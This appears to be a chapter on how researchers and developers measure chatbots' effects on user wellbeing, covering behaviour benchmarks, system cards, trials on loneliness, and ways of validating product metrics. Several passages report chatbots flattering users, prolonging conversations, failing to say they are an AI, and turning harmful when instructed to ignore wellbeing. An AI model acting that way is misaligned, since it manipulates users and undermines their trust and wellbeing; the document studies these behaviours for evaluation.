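### Tests of model behaviour

A classifier finds problems only after people have used the product, but a developer can test a chatbot before launch. The chatbot answers prepared messages, and a grader, usually another AI model, scores each answer against written criteria. The test doesn't measure anyone's wellbeing, so the result depends on the designers' beliefs about which answers are good for people.

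To build INTIMA, Kaffee and colleagues started with 53 Reddit posts in which people described their relationships with chatbots. They identified behaviours such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people, and had language models write 368 messages that illustrate 31 of them. Qwen-3, a language model, rates each answer to these messages as low, medium or high on traits in two groups. Traits that reinforce companionship include flattery, human-like language and attempts to keep the user talking. Traits that maintain boundaries include referring the user to other people and declining to act like a person.

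All four models that the researchers tested in 2025 reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist when users treated it as a friend or partner, but among the least likely to set boundaries when users disclosed problems such as anxiety. OpenAI's o3-mini set more boundaries when users made such disclosures. A single average would have hidden this difference. Longer answers were also more likely to show any trait, good or bad, so a developer could change its scores by making the chatbot briefer.

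HumaneBench, which the organisation Building Humane Technology released in 2025, measures how easily a developer or user could turn off a chatbot's good behaviour. It tests each chatbot on the same scenarios with its default settings, with an instruction to put the user's wellbeing first, and with an instruction to ignore it. AI models grade the answers. Most of the chatbots in the first round became actively harmful when told to ignore wellbeing, so a good score under default settings is weak evidence of how a product will behave if its developer has given the model other instructions.

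The Flourishing AI Benchmark, released in 2025 by Gloo, a technology company that serves churches, defines wellbeing much more broadly, covering character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The best of the 28 models in the first round scored 72 out of 100. The overall score is a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A chatbot that scored 90 in six areas and 30 in the seventh would get 77 overall, compared with 81 for an ordinary average. That penalty seems right if the weak area is health, but a user who isn't religious may not consider a low faith score a weakness.

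In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object that HumaneBench and similar tests rely largely on artificial messages. They instead searched WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, for opening messages that had drawn a bad reply. They judged replies by rules they developed with advice from psychologists and people who work on trust and safety. Under these rules, a chatbot shouldn't, for instance, claim to have a body or hobbies, flatter people unprompted, or prolong a conversation beyond what the user asked for. An informed adult can override any of the rules, for example by asking for roleplay, which partly answers the charge of paternalism.

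The researchers filtered 1.4 million English prompts with three classifiers of increasing strength and removed duplicates, which left only 322 messages. They had AI models write another 647, based on real messages but more likely to provoke a violation. Each of the test's 3,147 checks pairs a message with a rule that at least one of three older chatbots broke when replying to it. This selection concentrates the test on difficult cases, so its scores don't show how often a chatbot breaks the rules in ordinary use.

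| Model | Released | Checks violated |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.7 | September 2026 | 13.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 27.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 28.6% |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 67.3% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are more capable than Grok-4.7 on general benchmarks, but they broke more rules. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason made almost no difference. This suggests that good behaviour on the test depends on what developers train for and doesn't automatically follow from greater ability.

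The grader, Claude Opus 4.6, was made by a company whose models were in the test, so Huang and colleagues repeated the grading with models from OpenAI and Google. The ranking hardly changed. They had published the opening messages in May 2026, so developers could have trained later models on them. To check for this, they tested 16 models on 229 longer conversations that they had kept private. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra still came first and second, with violations in 20.1% and 24.0% of checks.

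The total gives each check the same weight, so saying "we" about humanity counts as much as presenting the chatbot as a replacement for friends. This can hide a change for the worse on a single check. Claude Opus 5.5 broke slightly fewer rules overall than the Claude Opus models from earlier in the year, but when a user seemed to take it for a person, it failed to say that it was an AI more often than Claude Opus 4.7 did, by 16.3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues also note that a violation is a behaviour that earlier research links to risk, and doesn't show that anyone came to harm.

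### Developers' own tests

Developers publish their own results in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future releases. The table compares the updated GPT-5 with the August version on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each category.

| | August 2025 | October 2025 |
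|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50% of answers acceptable | 97% |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |

According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), AI models graded the answers, and the tests concentrate on cases that existing models handled badly. This selection favors newer models. Suppose two chatbots each respond badly in 1,000 of the same 10,000 conversations, but their failures are unrelated. On a test of only the older chatbot's failures, the older one will score 0% and the newer one about 90%, although they are equally good. OpenAI's update may well have been a major improvement, but the difference between 50% and 97% doesn't measure its size.

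Other comparisons showed smaller improvements. OpenAI estimates that unacceptable answers to emotionally reliant users fell by about 80% in real use. Clinicians who compared the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations of this type found 42% fewer unacceptable answers. The clinicians used a different older model as their baseline, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a company could choose which of them to advertise.

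OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes similar tests for the company's current flagship. The rules on emotional reliance are stricter for users under 18, with whom the model must not engage in romantic roleplay or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories of the test for teenagers, including emotional reliance. OpenAI warns that readers shouldn't generally compare scores across system cards, because the policies, graders and test conversations change. Readers can therefore compare each model with its predecessor, but can't follow a single measure from 2025 to 2026.

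Anthropic has concentrated on sycophancy and on conversations about suicide and self-harm. It found that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well on user wellbeing as Claude Opus 4.8, but that two other new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, did worse than earlier ones in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic says it largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on its own website. People who use these models through another company's app don't necessarily get those instructions, so a developer has to test the finished product as well as the model.

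### What counts as a good answer

OpenAI published a model reply to a user who prefers talking to AIs over real people. In it, ChatGPT says it is glad the user enjoys their conversations, explains that it is there to add to what people offer, not replace it, and describes what is special about human company. It ends by asking what makes talking to it easier or better than talking to people.

OpenAI presents this as the behaviour it wants. Under the rules that Huang and colleagues use, a chatbot shouldn't present itself as having emotions, so saying that it is glad could count as a violation. A grader using INTIMA could credit the reply for pointing the user towards people and mark it down for asking a question that keeps the conversation going. Platformer criticises the question too, because it invites a user who may be growing dependent to say what he likes about the chatbot. A therapist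 might ask the same question to find out what the user misses in other people. Graders could therefore disagree about the reply even if each applied its own criteria perfectly.

Clinicians also disagree about which answers are desirable. When OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists judge this, they agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of judgements, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability. Some of that agreement would arise by chance. If two clinicians each approved 80% of answers at random, they would agree on 68% (0.8² + 0.2²), so 71% would be barely better than chance. If each approved half at random, they would agree on 50%, and 71% would be much better than chance. OpenAI doesn't publish the figures needed to tell which case applies.

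On OpenAI's test of emotional reliance, an automated grader judged that 97% of the chatbot's answers followed OpenAI's guide. We can't infer that clinicians would approve of 97% of the answers, because they often disagree about which ones are acceptable.

Most tests also judge one reply at a time, whereas Morrin and colleagues argue that harm often builds up over hundreds of messages. Each reply may be acceptable on its own while the user sleeps less and grows more certain of a false belief. Morrin and colleagues point to Psychosis-bench, a test that uses 12-turn conversations. After each turn, a grader scores from 0 to 2 how far the chatbot confirms a delusion and how far it helps with something harmful, and records whether it offers help. The scores show when a conversation starts to go wrong, although 12 turns is short compared with the cases that worry clinicians.

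Many safety tests count a chatbot's refusal to continue as a success. Morrin and colleagues note that psychotherapy patients tend to do worse when a therapist ends treatment abruptly, and that people who call a crisis line often improve while someone stays with them. They don't claim that chatbot refusals have the same effect, because nobody has tested it. Until someone does, a developer that counts every refusal as a success can't know whether a higher score means users are better off.

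## What trials find about chatbot use and wellbeing

Whether users are better off depends on their lives outside the chat, so researchers have to follow people as well as grade the chatbot's answers. In most studies, users choose how much they use a chatbot. In a few, researchers assign use at random, for example by paying randomly chosen people to stop for two weeks. Random assignment lets researchers separate a chatbot's effects on people from the reasons some people use it more than others.

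### When people choose how much to use

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of ChatGPT in 2025. In OpenAI's study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and offered users a short pop-up survey. They received 2,333 replies from randomly selected users of ChatGPT's voice mode and 1,743 from power users, who had been among the thousand heaviest users of that mode on at least one day. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority of each group said either.

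The survey questions were about ChatGPT, not about how people's lives were going, and only users who chose to answer a pop-up took part. The results therefore can't show whether heavy use is good for anyone. Conversations from roughly 6,000 power users do suggest studying the small number who showed signs of emotional involvement in more than half of their conversations. Most of the power users rarely or never showed such signs.

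The other part was a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, who asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to a text chatbot, a professional-sounding voice or a warmer, more expressive voice. They also randomly assigned the topic: anything the person liked, a daily personal prompt (such as what they were most grateful for) or an impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped modern technology).

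Fang and colleagues did not assign how long people talked to the chatbot. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, with a range from 1 minute to nearly 28. People who talked for longer ended the trial lonelier, saw less of other people, depended more on the chatbot and had more problematic use, even after adjusting for their earlier scores.

An invented example shows why this link doesn't reveal the effect of the extra minutes. A hundred people start a month equally lonely. Eighty of them have an ordinary month, chat for 4 minutes a day and end it as lonely as they began. The other twenty lose a partner or a job, which would raise their loneliness by 0.5 points. They turn to the chatbot for 12 minutes a day, which lowers their loneliness by 0.2 points. At the end, the heavy users are 0.3 points lonelier than the light users, although the chatbot helped them. Adjusting for loneliness at the start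 doesn't remove this gap, because both groups started at the same level. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a joint summary by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, also says that the correlations with long daily use aren't causal.

The trial assigned chatbots at random, which allows a rough check on whether extra time does harm. People with the warm voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, 42% longer than the 4.4 minutes of people with the text chatbot. If extra minutes did serious harm, the warm-voice group should have ended up worse off. In their March 2025 paper, Fang and colleagues instead report that this group was less lonely and less dependent when they compared people who talked for equally long. That comparison isn't purely random, because people chose how long to talk after they knew which chatbot they had. Their later abstract reports no significant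 effects of the assigned chatbots or topics. These results are weak evidence that extra time is harmless, since the groups differed by less than two minutes a day and a voice may affect people in other ways.

On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised less over the four weeks. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so neither change is evidence that chatbots help or harm. Holidays or the season could explain both. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 1,558 did not complete the study.

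### Following users for a year

Researchers who survey the same people twice can at least see what came first. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used the app, whether they used it for companionship and how much they confided in it. Their wellbeing questionnaire covered life satisfaction, feelings, loneliness, belonging and support from others.

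Their model splits the link between early use and later wellbeing into a direct part and an indirect part that runs through later use:

indirect association = a × b

Here a is how strongly initial use predicts use a year later, and b is how strongly use a year later is associated with wellbeing at that time, among people with the same initial use and wellbeing. The product of a and b was −0.03 for intensity of use and −0.02 for companionship and confiding. A product of −0.03 means that someone whose initial use was one standard deviation above average would, by this route, have wellbeing 0.03 standard deviations lower. The direct associations were at least as large, at −0.03 or −0.04, but the estimates were less precise and none was statistically significant.

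Zhang and colleagues then accounted for the time people spent with others in person. Heavier users spent less time with others (−0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing (a coefficient of about 0.14). Multiplying the two gives about −0.02, the part of the link between use and wellbeing that contact explains. They conclude that reduced contact mainly explains the link, but their figures support a weaker claim. For intensity of use, the association that remained after they allowed for contact was −0.06, about three times the part that contact explained. This remaining association was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show it is zero.

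Timing is a bigger problem, because the researchers measured later use, social contact and wellbeing in the same survey. A man who became depressed in the eighth month might stop seeing friends, feel worse about his life and use the app more in the evenings, and the model's coefficients would have the same signs. The model adjusts for wellbeing at the start, which counts against the simplest alternative, that unhappy people were already using the app more. But it can't show that using the app less would have made anyone happier.

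Nearly two thirds of the original participants didn't return, mostly because they had left the recruitment site. Heavy users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to come back. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this with a model of who returns, but the model could only account for characteristics they had measured. Among those who returned, people who had used the app most intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it. Character.AI could count their continued use as successful retention, but in the same survey it was associated with slightly lower wellbeing.

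Surveying people repeatedly lets researchers test both whether chatbot use predicts later loneliness and whether loneliness predicts later use. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, a rise in social chatbot use predicted a rise in loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, they found evidence only that people who felt disconnected later used chatbots more. Whether chatbots looked harmful therefore depended on which measure they used. Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes the study as exploratory and quotes Dunn as saying that turning to AI can "potentially exacerbate" loneliness. The data don't support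 a much stronger claim than that.

Another approach is the quasi-experiment, which compares people who took up a chatbot with similar people who didn't, without assigning them at random. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with social media data. According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the effects depended heavily on context. People who take up a companion may be going through something their earlier posts don't reveal, which could skew the comparison.

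### Two weeks without AI assistants

The best evidence on stopping chatbot use comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a trial that used the method of the Facebook deactivation studies. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked each participant's list of recent ChatGPT conversations to detect use on other devices.

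The table shows how much more the fourteen-day group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, during the two weeks | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Loneliness, two weeks after use resumed | −0.16 | 0.02 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Feeling supported by others | +0.10 | 0.02 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.05 |
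| Time spent working | −0.05 | 0.58 |

In short daily surveys, participants who had stopped also reported interacting with more people each day, and the gap between the groups widened during the trial. Their emotional state and broader psychological wellbeing didn't change significantly.

The effect on loneliness is small. A fall of 0.10 would move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. The estimate is also uncertain, with a p-value of 0.028 that implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.19 to −0.01. Zhao and colleagues had chosen the sample size to detect an effect of 0.3, three times as large. When a sample is too small to detect an effect reliably, statistically significant estimates tend to exaggerate it, so the true effect may well be smaller.

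Participants knew whether they had stopped using the assistant, so some may have reported less loneliness because they expected to feel less lonely. The comparison group's one-day break reduces this problem but does not remove it. Mood did not change, which is some evidence against the problem, because participants who reported what they thought the researchers hoped to hear would probably have said they felt happier too. But those who had stopped could easily have guessed that the study was about seeing people, and all the social outcomes are self-reported.

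The follow-up shows that self-reported use can differ from recorded use. Two weeks after the break ended, people in the fourteen-day group said they used AI much less than the others (−0.43). But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT usage data, the two groups didn't differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. Lower use after the break therefore doesn't clearly explain why the fall in loneliness lasted. Perhaps people kept up the habits they had formed during the break.

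Uneven dropout could also have affected the result. About 86% of the fourteen-day group, who could earn $80 for complying, completed the last survey of the main study, compared with 74% of the one-day group, who could earn $5.71. If the least lonely people in the one-day group dropped out, the long break would look better than it was. Zhao and colleagues report similar estimates when they weight the data to correct for dropout. Their main analysis also differed from the one they had registered in advance, but the alternative analyses gave similar results. OpenAI paid part of the participants' compensation and, according to the researchers, had no say in the design or publication.

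These participants rarely used ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations Zhao and colleagues collected. In written comments, 8% of the long-break group said they had turned to people for things they would otherwise have got from AI, such as by asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. A larger share, 19%, described seeking out more contact in general, and 42% noticed little or no change.

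If this explanation is right, the usual metrics and tests would miss the harm. A woman might ask ChatGPT for a soup recipe instead of phoning her mother. She gets a good recipe, leaves after a minute and gives it a thumbs-up. A classifier for emotional reliance would flag nothing, and the log wouldn't show that she would otherwise have made the call. The mother may have found the call a nuisance, though, and a faster answer has its own value. Zhao and colleagues suggest designing AI assistants to support contact between people, rather than giving them up.

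The trial also doesn't show that spending more time with AI is worse for users. It compared usual use with none, and people who used AI for longer each day didn't benefit more from stopping, although people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did. Both comparisons are between people who had chosen their own habits, so they are less reliable than the main result. Still, a team that cut the average visit from twenty minutes to ten could not assume that it had made users less lonely.

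### Liking a warm chatbot and wanting it

Researchers can also keep use about the same and vary the chatbot. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a language model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They had found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship. By adding more or less of it, they made five versions of the model, ranging from a cold, formal one to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user. They randomly assigned participants to these versions and, separately, to discuss either personal matters or UK policy.

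The trial measured both *liking*, how engaging and pleasant people found the conversations, and *wanting*, the urge to continue them. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen a little and ratings of the distant ones had risen. Wanting didn't fade in the same way. Participants felt 6 points sadder when conversations with the relationship-seeking versions ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

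Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. That figure alone means little, because about a quarter of people would show this pattern if both ratings rose or fell at random, so the comparison between versions is more informative. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one. When people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking version were compared with people who discussed policy with a distant one, the difference was one more person for every 11.

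After a month, relationship-seeking had made no discernible difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a range from −0.05 to 0.05) or to social health, which combined loneliness and social connection (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). These ranges rule out an average effect much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. People felt better right after talking to a friendly version, but that benefit shrank over the weeks. Those who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (−0.06).

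The study compared versions of a chatbot, so it can't show whether using any of them for a month was better than using none. Kirk and colleagues also surveyed another 1,506 people who had only one conversation, but they didn't assign people at random between the two studies. The model was also much smaller than the leading ones. The result matters to product teams mainly because the ratings changed over the month. A team that compared the versions on the first day's ratings would choose a friendly one. A month later, its advantage in ratings would have shrunk by more than half, and users' attachment might still bring them back without any measurable gain in wellbeing.

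*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes a three-week experiment with a sample that matched the US census. Over the three weeks, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they grew less satisfied with their real social interactions. Given a choice of chatbot styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better.

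### Evidence that chatbots ease loneliness

Other experiments find that chatbots help, and some of them have stronger comparison groups than the studies that find harm. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) begins with user reviews of companion apps, which often credit the apps with easing loneliness. Reviews come only from people who care enough to write them, so the researchers also ran experiments. Of the activities they compared, only interacting with a person relieved loneliness as much as an AI companion did. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of this research, specifies that the person was a stranger and that the companion did better than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based assistant.

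This is good evidence that chatbots do more to comfort lonely people than keep them occupied, since YouTube didn't work as well. It covers only the short term, though. Schoenberger, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, quotes a marketing scholar who praises the rigour of the research and describes its finding as "momentary relief from loneliness". Such relief is useful, but a short trial can't show what happens to people who use a chatbot every day.

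The review also describes a longer study in which loneliness fell among people who texted daily with a companion chatbot, but fell more among people who texted with a randomly assigned human peer. The human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations, so the study may understate what a better companion could do. Some people also have no peer willing to text with them.

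The Flourish app was the only product in the audit of farewells that never tried to keep users from leaving. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial with students at several institutions, reports that the app improved positive feelings such as calm but apparently did little about negative feelings such as anxiety. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester as students got to know each other, but it fell significantly faster among those with the app.

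The comparison group let the researchers account for friendships that students would have made without the app, and the app showed a benefit beyond those. The researchers included every participant in the analysis, however little they used the app, so the result doesn't depend on enthusiasts. Students knew whether they had the app, so their expectations may have contributed to the result. Flourish was also built for wellbeing, so the trial doesn't show that a general assistant would have the same effect. Nor does it show that spending more time on Flourish would be better.

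### Why the results differ

The findings that companions ease loneliness and that giving up assistants eases it can both be right, because the studies compare chatbots with different things. Suppose an evening of videos leaves a man as lonely as before, an evening with a companion character lowers his loneliness by 2 points, and an evening with a friend lowers it by 3. A researcher would find a benefit of 2 points when comparing the character with videos, but a loss of 1 point when comparing it with the friend. Over a month, the effect depends on what the character replaces. If it replaces videos on one evening in three and friends on the other two, the gains and losses cancel out.

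The trade-off is less favourable for an assistant. It offers little company, so even a small loss of contact with people can outweigh the benefit. This is consistent with the task-based assistant doing worse than a companion, and with the result of the two-week break.

The length of a study affects which benefits and harms it can detect. Relief comes within minutes, and in the trial by Kirk and colleagues it was already fading after four weeks. Friendships weaken more slowly. A friend will probably ask again after being turned down twice, but may not after six months of refusals. An experiment that lasts an afternoon will capture most of the relief and almost none of the harm to friendships. A year-long survey can capture both, but without random assignment its results also reflect the breakups and illnesses that led people to use chatbots.

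Users also differ in how easily they can make friends. Students at the start of a semester are surrounded by people who want to make friends too, so they have opportunities to act on an app's encouragement. Stanford University (2026) describes a survey in which intense companion use was associated with lower wellbeing among people with small social networks, most strongly when they had come for companionship. A companion would seem most valuable to these people, since they have fewer friends for it to replace. Either a companion is a poor substitute even for them, or those whose lives were already going worst use it most intensely. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and a trial with a representative sample would include too few such people to settle the question.

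These trials compared some chatbot use with none, or one chatbot with another. None randomly assigned people to different amounts of ordinary use, such as ten minutes a day or forty. A team that wants to know whether an extra half hour a day in its own product improves or worsens wellbeing would have to run that experiment itself.

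## Testing whether a measure tracks the good it stands for

A long trial can show whether a product helps people, but a team that launches changes every week can't run one for each change, so it has to rely on metrics available within days. A metric's *construct validity* is the degree to which it captures the concept it is named after. To test construct validity, a team needs evidence from outside the metric, such as experts' judgements of past changes, a user signal the team already trusts, or what later happened to the users.

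### Past experiments with known answers

*Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) describes how analysts at Bing check new metrics against past A/B tests. The analysts have labelled each test positive or negative, according to whether the change improved users' experience. A good metric should have risen in the positive tests and fallen in the negative ones, or the reverse if lower is better.

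Labeling the experiments takes the most work. Launch decisions make poor labels because companies launch many technical changes that users never notice, and a good idea may fail in its first version. If the labels came from existing metrics, a new metric would score well for repeating their mistakes. So the person who ran each experiment and a panel of analysts also consider user studies, feedback and any other evidence before they choose a label. They deliberately include tests in which a known bug hurt users, like the one that made Bing's results worse, and tests in which the current metrics were wrong.

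An analyst then computes the new metric for every experiment and counts a change as significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error. The metric gets two scores:

sensitivity = experiments with a significant change / all experiments

label agreement = the larger of (agreements, disagreements) / all experiments

An experiment counts as an agreement if its label is positive and the metric rises significantly, or if its label is negative and the metric falls significantly. The formula takes the larger count because lower values are better for some metrics, such as page load time.

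Suppose a chatbot company has 40 labelled experiments, and messages per user changed significantly in 12 of them.

| Agreements | Disagreements | What it suggests | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | Count more messages as better | 22.5% |
| 3 | 9 | Count more messages as worse | 22.5% |
| 6 | 6 | The metric has no fixed sign | 15% |

With only twelve cases, a metric unrelated to users' experience would produce a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 about 15% of the time, so the first two results support a sign without proving it. A split of 11 to 1 would be much stronger evidence, because chance produces one at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. If the split is even, the analyst should look for a pattern. For example, messages may have increased with the good changes to language practice and decreased with the good changes to factual answers. The metric would then have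 a conditional direction, and the company could use it separately for each purpose.

The score is flawed because it doesn't penalize disagreements with the label. A metric that changed significantly in only three experiments and agreed with the label each time would get 7.5%, half the score of the metric that was right six times and wrong six times. Dmitriev and Wu also give a formula that subtracts disagreements, which would rank the first metric higher. They mostly use the simpler formula because disagreements at Bing usually had known causes, and analysts could spot them from other metrics.

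In Bing's experiments, queries per user, queries per session and the click rate on ads all matched the labels better when a decrease counted as an improvement. Sessions per user, a key part of Bing's overall evaluation criterion, had the lowest label agreement of the common metrics that Dmitriev and Wu compared. They attribute this to how rarely it changes in a short experiment, so it may still point the right way. A small change of definition can greatly improve a metric. They replaced the time until a user's first click with the time until her first long click, after which she stays away from Bing for at least 30 seconds. Sensitivity almost doubled and label agreement tripled, with no more disagreements than before.

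A company can also run experiments in which it knows in advance whether the change is an improvement. *Search Engine Evaluation based on Search Engine Switching Prediction* (Arkhipova, Grauer and colleagues, 2015) used eight experiments at the Russian search engine Yandex. Five tested improvements. In the other three, Yandex worsened its special results (such as images), swapped two results at random or went back to a year-old ranking algorithm.

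| Metric | Right | Wrong | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Predicted switching to another search engine | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Abandoned queries | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Time to first click | 1 | 2 | 5 |

They also ran three tests in which both groups got the same version, and none of the metrics showed a significant difference. This is a useful check on the software, because a metric that often differs significantly between identical versions is broken. Another version of the switching metric, which treated clicks on special results as a separate kind of action, gave the wrong answer in one of the eight experiments. That experiment had changed the special results, so clicks on them partly reflected what was on the page rather than how satisfied users were.

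The method depends on accurate labels. An expert can usually see that swapping two search results makes the page worse. But to label a chatbot update for its effect on loneliness, a panel would have to answer questions that month-long trials haven't settled, and clinicians often disagree about a single reply. Dmitriev and Wu warn that a hand-picked collection of experiments is biased, and encourage analysts to repeat the evaluation on a random sample of recent experiments. Even a random sample covers only the kinds of change the company has already tried.

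### One trusted signal

A team without labelled experiments can start from a single user action whose meaning it trusts. The Twitter model of hidden value from the first section uses clicks on the "See less often" button. Clicking it is the model's *anchor variable*, a behaviour for which the researchers assume they know the probability that the user valued the item, in this case zero. The model's other inputs are a log of everything users did and a diagram of which actions depend on which.

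A simplified example shows how a team can use one button to estimate how often users value the notifications they act on in other ways. An app sends 1,000 notifications, and the team assumes that users value half of them. Users press "See less often" on 50. If nobody presses it on a notification they value, all 50 presses fall on the 500 unvalued ones, so each press stands for ten unvalued notifications. Users click on 300 notifications and press the button on 12 of those, so about 120 of the 300 are unvalued and the rest, about 60%, are valued.

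| What the user did | Notifications | Presses | Share valued, if clicking makes no difference to pressing | Share valued, if people press more readily after clicking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 300 | 12 | 60% | 80% |
| Clicked and replied | 50 | 1 | 80% | 90% |
| Didn't click | 700 | 38 | 46% | 37% |

People often have to look at something before they know they don't want it, and the last column allows for this. If users press the button on one in five of the unvalued notifications they click on, the 12 presses represent only 60 unvalued notifications. An analyst who overlooked this would underestimate the value of clicks.

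The calculation depends on three assumptions besides the one about the button's meaning:

1. Whatever else a user did, she is more or less likely to press the button depending on whether she valued the item. Otherwise a press carries no information.
2. Pressing the button doesn't lead to any of the other actions in the model.
3. Once she has pressed it, her earlier clicks say nothing more about whether she valued the item.

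Milli and colleagues fitted the model to three days of notifications to millions of users. They started by assuming a 50% probability of value. A click raised it to 65%, watching a video to 77%, following a link to 84% and replying to 93%. When they left out the connection between clicking and pressing the button, a click appeared to lower the probability to 32%. The model also captured differences that would have been hard to write into a formula. When a user opened a notification from the phone's home screen and then used the app for a long time, the probability was 91%. When the long use followed a click inside the app, it was only 64%, presumably because the user was already there for some other reason.

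The order of these figures is more reliable than the percentages. To estimate how people behave towards things they don't value, the researchers compared notifications Twitter had sent at random with ones an algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. As they point out, an algorithm trained to get clicks will get more clicks for reasons unrelated to value, so the comparison gives only a rough estimate.

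They tested the model by checking whether its results made sense, for instance whether marking a tweet as a favourite was stronger evidence of value than clicking on it. They didn't test whether it increased engagement, because a feed that served people better might get fewer clicks, and a feed might get more clicks by showing posts that a measure of value should demote. Checking whether results make sense is a fairly weak test, because a model can match its designers' expectations and still be wrong. They suggest further tests, including comparing the model with users' answers to surveys.

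For a chatbot, the anchor could be a thumbs-down or a message saying the answer was wrong. These signals probably mean what they appear to mean, but they miss the errors that matter most here. If the chatbot wrongly tells a user that her blood test is normal, she has no reason to complain. If flattering and false answers never trigger the anchor, the first assumption fails for them, and the model will count them as valued.

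### Early results in place of late ones

Sometimes a company can measure the outcome it cares about only after six months, so it needs to know whether an early metric, called a surrogate, can stand in for that outcome. The best-known test is Prentice's criterion, which comes from medical statistics. According to Yin and colleagues, it was the first practical criterion for judging a surrogate. It requires that, once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome. Suppose the surrogate is the number of days a person used a chatbot in the first week. Among people with five such days, those who had the new version should then be doing as well after six months as those who had the old one. If they are doing worse, the new version affects them in some way that the number of days doesn't capture.

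A team can check the criterion only if it has already measured both the surrogate and the outcome in an experiment. Yin and colleagues also cite the objection that a surrogate can meet the criterion even when a treatment affects the outcome of someone whose surrogate it leaves unchanged.

A single early metric rarely captures everything, so the economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed combining many of them into a *surrogate index*, a prediction of the late outcome. An analyst first fits a formula that predicts the late outcome from early behaviour, using past users for whom she has both. She then runs a short experiment, applies the formula to each participant and compares the average predictions for the two versions.

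For example, suppose the formula for past users is

chance of still subscribing after six months = 20% + 5 points × days active in week one + 3 points × tasks finished in week one

If a new version adds 0.2 active days and 0.5 finished tasks for the average user, the index rises by 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 points, and the company knows the result in a week.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this method. The experiment must assign people at random. The early measures must capture the whole effect of the change, as in Prentice's criterion. Finally, early behaviour must predict the late outcome in the experiment the same way it did among past users.

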